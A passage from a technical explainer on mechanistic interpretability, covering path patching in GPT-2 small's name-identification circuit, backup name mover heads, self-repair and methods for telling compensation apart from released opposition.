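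Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The logit difference dropped by 46.7%, but the model's answer changed in only 4.2% of cases, and they consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift is still meaningful when several components contribute to one signal. Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. In the name task, by contrast, Makelov and colleagues had tested on new names and sentence templates.

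The debate has since moved towards how researchers choose the direction. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the paper by Grant and colleagues, which accepts that interventions can activate hidden pathways and says that the harm depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each part alone, the separate effects sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of a full patch. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect on the answer. Applied to MLP layer 8, this rule implies that everything outside the learned direction contributes about −55%.

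Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to training that rewards a larger effect. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the usual way at the last point of the residual stream moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole stream there. Changing only the training objective, to target the effect of the full patch, removed most of the excess across fourteen models. A large learned effect is therefore weak evidence for either two cancelling signals or none in MLP layer 8, and these results leave that question open.

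Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where no connection can bypass the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses directions for their independence from one another rather than for their effect. This second precaution seems necessary, because the excess in the film-review task arose in the residual stream itself.

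For path patching, the whole edge provides the same kind of reference. Suppose an experimenter learns a direction for the position signal between an S-inhibition head and a name mover. They can compare the direction's score with the whole edge's score on the same pair of sentences. If the direction scores much higher, it may combine a part of the signal that the name mover ignores with a part that does not differ between the two sentences.

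## Do indirect effects and compensation mislead the test?

Even with a well-chosen sender, receiver and replacement input, an experimenter can misjudge a route because other parts of the model react to the patch. Path patching blocks most of the reactions that happen before the change reaches the receiver, but none of those that happen afterwards.

### Before and after the receiver

Pass C blocks indirect paths through other attention heads, but pass D lets later components respond to the patch, and their response can hide its effect.

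Suppose a name mover writes a signal n, a backup head writes b = 0.8 × (1 − n), and the logit difference is n + b. On the clean input, n is 1 and b is 0. Replacing the signal from an earlier head lowers n to 0.5, and replacing the name mover's own output lowers it to 0.

| Experiment | Name mover | Backup | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Edge into the name mover, backup free to respond | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
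| Edge into the name mover, backup frozen | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Name mover's whole output | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Name mover's direct path to the logits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The edge into the name mover halves the name mover's output, but ordinary path patching scores that edge at only 0.1. The name mover's direct path to the logits gets its full score of 1.

When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, backup heads cannot hide a sender's contribution, because pass C holds them at their clean values. The final normalisation and the MLP layers after the sender can still respond, unless the experimenter also freezes the normalisation factor and those layers.

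When the receiver is an earlier head, the result depends on where the backup heads get their information. A patch into the name movers' queries leaves the backups with clean signals from the S-inhibition heads, so they can still attend to "Mary". A patch into the values of the S-inhibition heads changes what those heads send to both the name movers and the backups. If the backups rely on the same signal, the patch will disrupt them too. Backup heads should therefore distort the scores of the duplicate token and induction routes less than the scores of the edges into the name movers. In both cases, the negative name movers can compensate by lowering the "Mary" logit less when the name movers raise it less.

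### Reading the effect at the receiver

One remedy is to measure the patch's effect on the receiver as well as on the logits. Wang and colleagues patched the edges from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries and found that the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". Backup heads in later layers cannot offset this shift, because they compute their outputs after it has happened.

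For a query, the experimenter can calculate the new attention weights from the query saved in pass C. For a value, the experimenter can measure the change in the receiving head's output, preferably along a direction that later components are known to use.

A large change at the receiver doesn't show that the model's answer depends on that change. To test whether it does, the experimenter can repeat pass D with the suspected backup heads frozen. If the logit difference falls much further than before, those heads were compensating for part of the effect. Freezing every later head would be a mistake when the receiver is an S-inhibition head, because its signal has to pass through the name movers to reach the logits.

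When Wang and colleagues separated the position signal from the token signal, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' whole outputs because path patching would have left out some interactions among later heads. Later name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers depend on earlier heads in the same groups.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They then repeated path patching to the final state of the residual stream with those heads still knocked out. Heads that had slightly helped the right answer before the knockout were now the main contributors. The negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, now helped.

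From these results they selected eight heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group. They called them backup name movers, although the heads behave in different ways:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend and copy much as the name movers do.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both.
- 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it.
- 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

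Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot be "backups" in the sense of switching on when other heads fail. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so these two write exactly the same output whether or not 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are working. If their measured effect rose after the knockout, the cause must be a later MLP layer or the final normalisation. This also fits the earlier finding that three of the four backups most like name movers had almost the same effect with the name movers intact.

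The first search missed the backup heads because their direct effects were small in the undamaged model, not because something hid those effects, as happened in the toy example. Path patching on the clean run correctly showed that the model made little use of these heads, but it could not show what they would do after the name movers failed.

### What causes the repair?

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model of DeepMind's Chinchilla type that was trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly added to the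 logit of the model's original top answer.

"The Hydra Effect" describes examples in which replacing an attention layer's output made one later attention layer add more to the top answer's logit, a response the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

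These responses can give the same results when a model is tested. In a toy model from the same paper, the output is x plus a second term, and x normally equals u. With erasure, the second term is always −x, so the output is always 0. With true self-repair, the second term is 0 as long as x is normal and becomes u when x is removed, so the output is u in both cases. Removing x therefore changes the output in neither model, and patching only the direct edge from x lowers it by u in both. The models differ before any intervention, when the second term is −u under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

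In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit when a head's output is replaced, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If replacing the output removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the lost direct effect.

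Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head that writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream lowers this number to S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, with an old logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a direct loss of 0.5, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The logit difference is less affected, because the rescaling multiplies only the gap between two logits. If the gap is 3.5, the same ratio and direct loss lower it by 0.44.

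They also traced some of the repair to individual MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's output, an opposing effect that weakens when the head is removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but which neurons did so varied from prompt to prompt.

More speculatively, Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it removes the cue for the others. This would explain why the backup name movers sometimes copy names on other text even when no part of the model is damaged. Previous token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired this way, but Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

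### Separating the responses

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) showed how much the different responses matter. They used the name task to study heads that, like the name movers, attend to the right name and raise its logit. In six Pythia models, they switched off enough of these heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the experiment with the backups frozen at their clean outputs, and again with two copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, frozen as well. The table shows results for three of the models.

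| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | With backups frozen | With backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the damage slightly improved the logit difference, and most of the repair came from the suppressors. In the largest model, more than two thirds of the loss reached the output, although freezing the backups still increased the loss by 0.30. A small effect at the output is therefore weaker evidence that a route is unimportant in the smallest model than in the largest.

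Gupta and colleagues also removed the damaged heads' signal only from the inputs of selected later heads, which is close to path patching. The suppressors then suppressed less. The backups hardly changed, or contributed slightly less, although they had contributed more when the damaged heads were switched off completely. So the backups seem to react to changes elsewhere in the computation. Someone who patched only the edge from a name mover to a backup could wrongly conclude that the backup does not compensate for the name mover.

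### Looking for backups after removing the main heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, damage the model first to search for components that matter only after damage. The experimenter chooses a primary set of heads, such as the three name movers. The experimenter then measures how much removing each other head changes the model's output, first with the primary set present and then with it removed. A head's score is the increase from the first measurement to the second.

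They prove that a perfect backup and an irrelevant component can give identical measurements when components are measured one at a time in the undamaged model. Their example is an OR like the one in the earlier table.

The researchers tested the search on GPT-2 small with 96 name sentences per run, removing heads by setting their outputs to zero. They measured how often a randomly chosen backup head from Wang and colleagues' list ranked above a randomly chosen other head, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The search achieved 94.1%, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the undamaged model. Ranking heads by their effect in the damaged model alone gave 75.8%, so comparing the damaged and undamaged states was important.

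They also removed sets of three other heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. The search then achieved only about 40%, so general damage does not reveal the backups. Even with the name movers removed, only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads.

Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Measurements of what the heads wrote directly towards the right answer explain why the drop was so small:

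| Heads | Undamaged model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups tripled their contribution, but the other heads accounted for slightly more of the repair, about half of the total. These other heads include the two negative name movers, and their combined contribution to the right answer changed from negative to positive.

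After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the backups at their undamaged outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, confirming that the backups' response matters. That drop was only about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, perhaps because other components responded to the freezing.

The method requires the experimenter to already know which heads to remove. It also gave a much weaker signal outside the backup name movers. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

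### Was the opposition there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair is the loss of existing opposition rather than new activity. On their account, some components counteract a signal all the time and stop when an experimenter removes it.

To test this, they vary the damage gradually. They take two matched inputs with opposite answers and describe any value of a component by a number λ, the dose. The component has its clean value at λ = 1, its value on the partner input at λ = −1, and the midpoint of the two at λ = 0. If the clean value is 3 and the partner's is 1, setting the component to 0 corresponds to λ = −2, which overshoots the partner's value.

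At each dose they measure how much a later component r contributes to the right answer, and they fit a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γ × λ

A component is a counterweight if its slope γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the original signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive. If a component switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

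The main experiments had four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later neurons and directions that these neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the line gives a contribution of −1.06 on true statements in the undamaged model and +0.40 when the signal is inverted.

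They then applied the test to GPT-2 small by swapping the two names and varying the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads from the published circuit and related work are in layers 10 and 11, where this change can reach them. Seven of the ten responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights, including four backups and name mover 10.0. Negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, seven times the next largest. The other negative name mover, 11.10, responded along a curve, which became nearly straight when they applied the same change to 10.7 as well.

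The results support a gradual response better than a switch. Gong and colleagues also saw a gradual response when they weakened the name movers in steps of 25%. The size of the backups' outputs grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. However, an average over several heads and many sentences could hide switches with different thresholds. Ahmad and colleagues also report that a curve predicted the responses at intermediate doses better than a straight line did, and that the responses level off beyond λ = −1.

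But a head can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer. For example, a head that contributes 0.5 − 0.3λ adds 0.2 in the undamaged model and 0.8 at full inversion, so it counts as a counterweight even though it helps in both cases. The eight backups resemble this head, since together they already added 0.57 before any damage. "Released opposition" therefore describes head 10.7 well, but it fits the backups as a group less well.

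The two studies also disagree about individual heads. Gong and colleagues present head 10.6 as a typical backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for 10.6. However, they changed only two of the three name movers, which left 10.0 able to respond, and they measured 10.6's total effect on the answer instead of its direct contribution. Whether a head counts as a backup may therefore depend on the kind of damage.

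### Used, idle or in reserve?

The same reasoning applies to routes, so the experimenter needs to score each edge twice, once on the ordinary clean run and once on a run where the main route stays patched. In this simplified table, a positive score means the edge helps the model give the right answer.

| Role of the edge | Score with main route intact | Score with main route patched | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
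| Used independently | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In reserve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposing, released by the damage | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The experimenter has to report both scores, because a single score of zero cannot distinguish an idle route from one in reserve, and the growth in the score alone cannot distinguish a reserve from a released opposition. That growth equals the interaction term with its sign reversed, which is one reason why, as noted earlier, the interaction term's sign does not identify backup heads.

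Gong and colleagues' method treats the last two rows differently because it measures the size of an effect without its sign. A reserve's effect grows from 0 to 1 and ranks high, while a released opposition's effect shrinks from 1 to 0 and ranks low. This ranking suits a search for backups, but it can miss a head such as 10.7 that helps keep the answer intact. Ahmad and colleagues' slope puts both roles in the same class, so one has to check the contribution at λ = 1 to tell them apart.

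"Idle" also applies only to the inputs and ablations that have been tested. An edge that scores zero both with and without the name mover heads could still matter if the S-inhibition heads were ablated.
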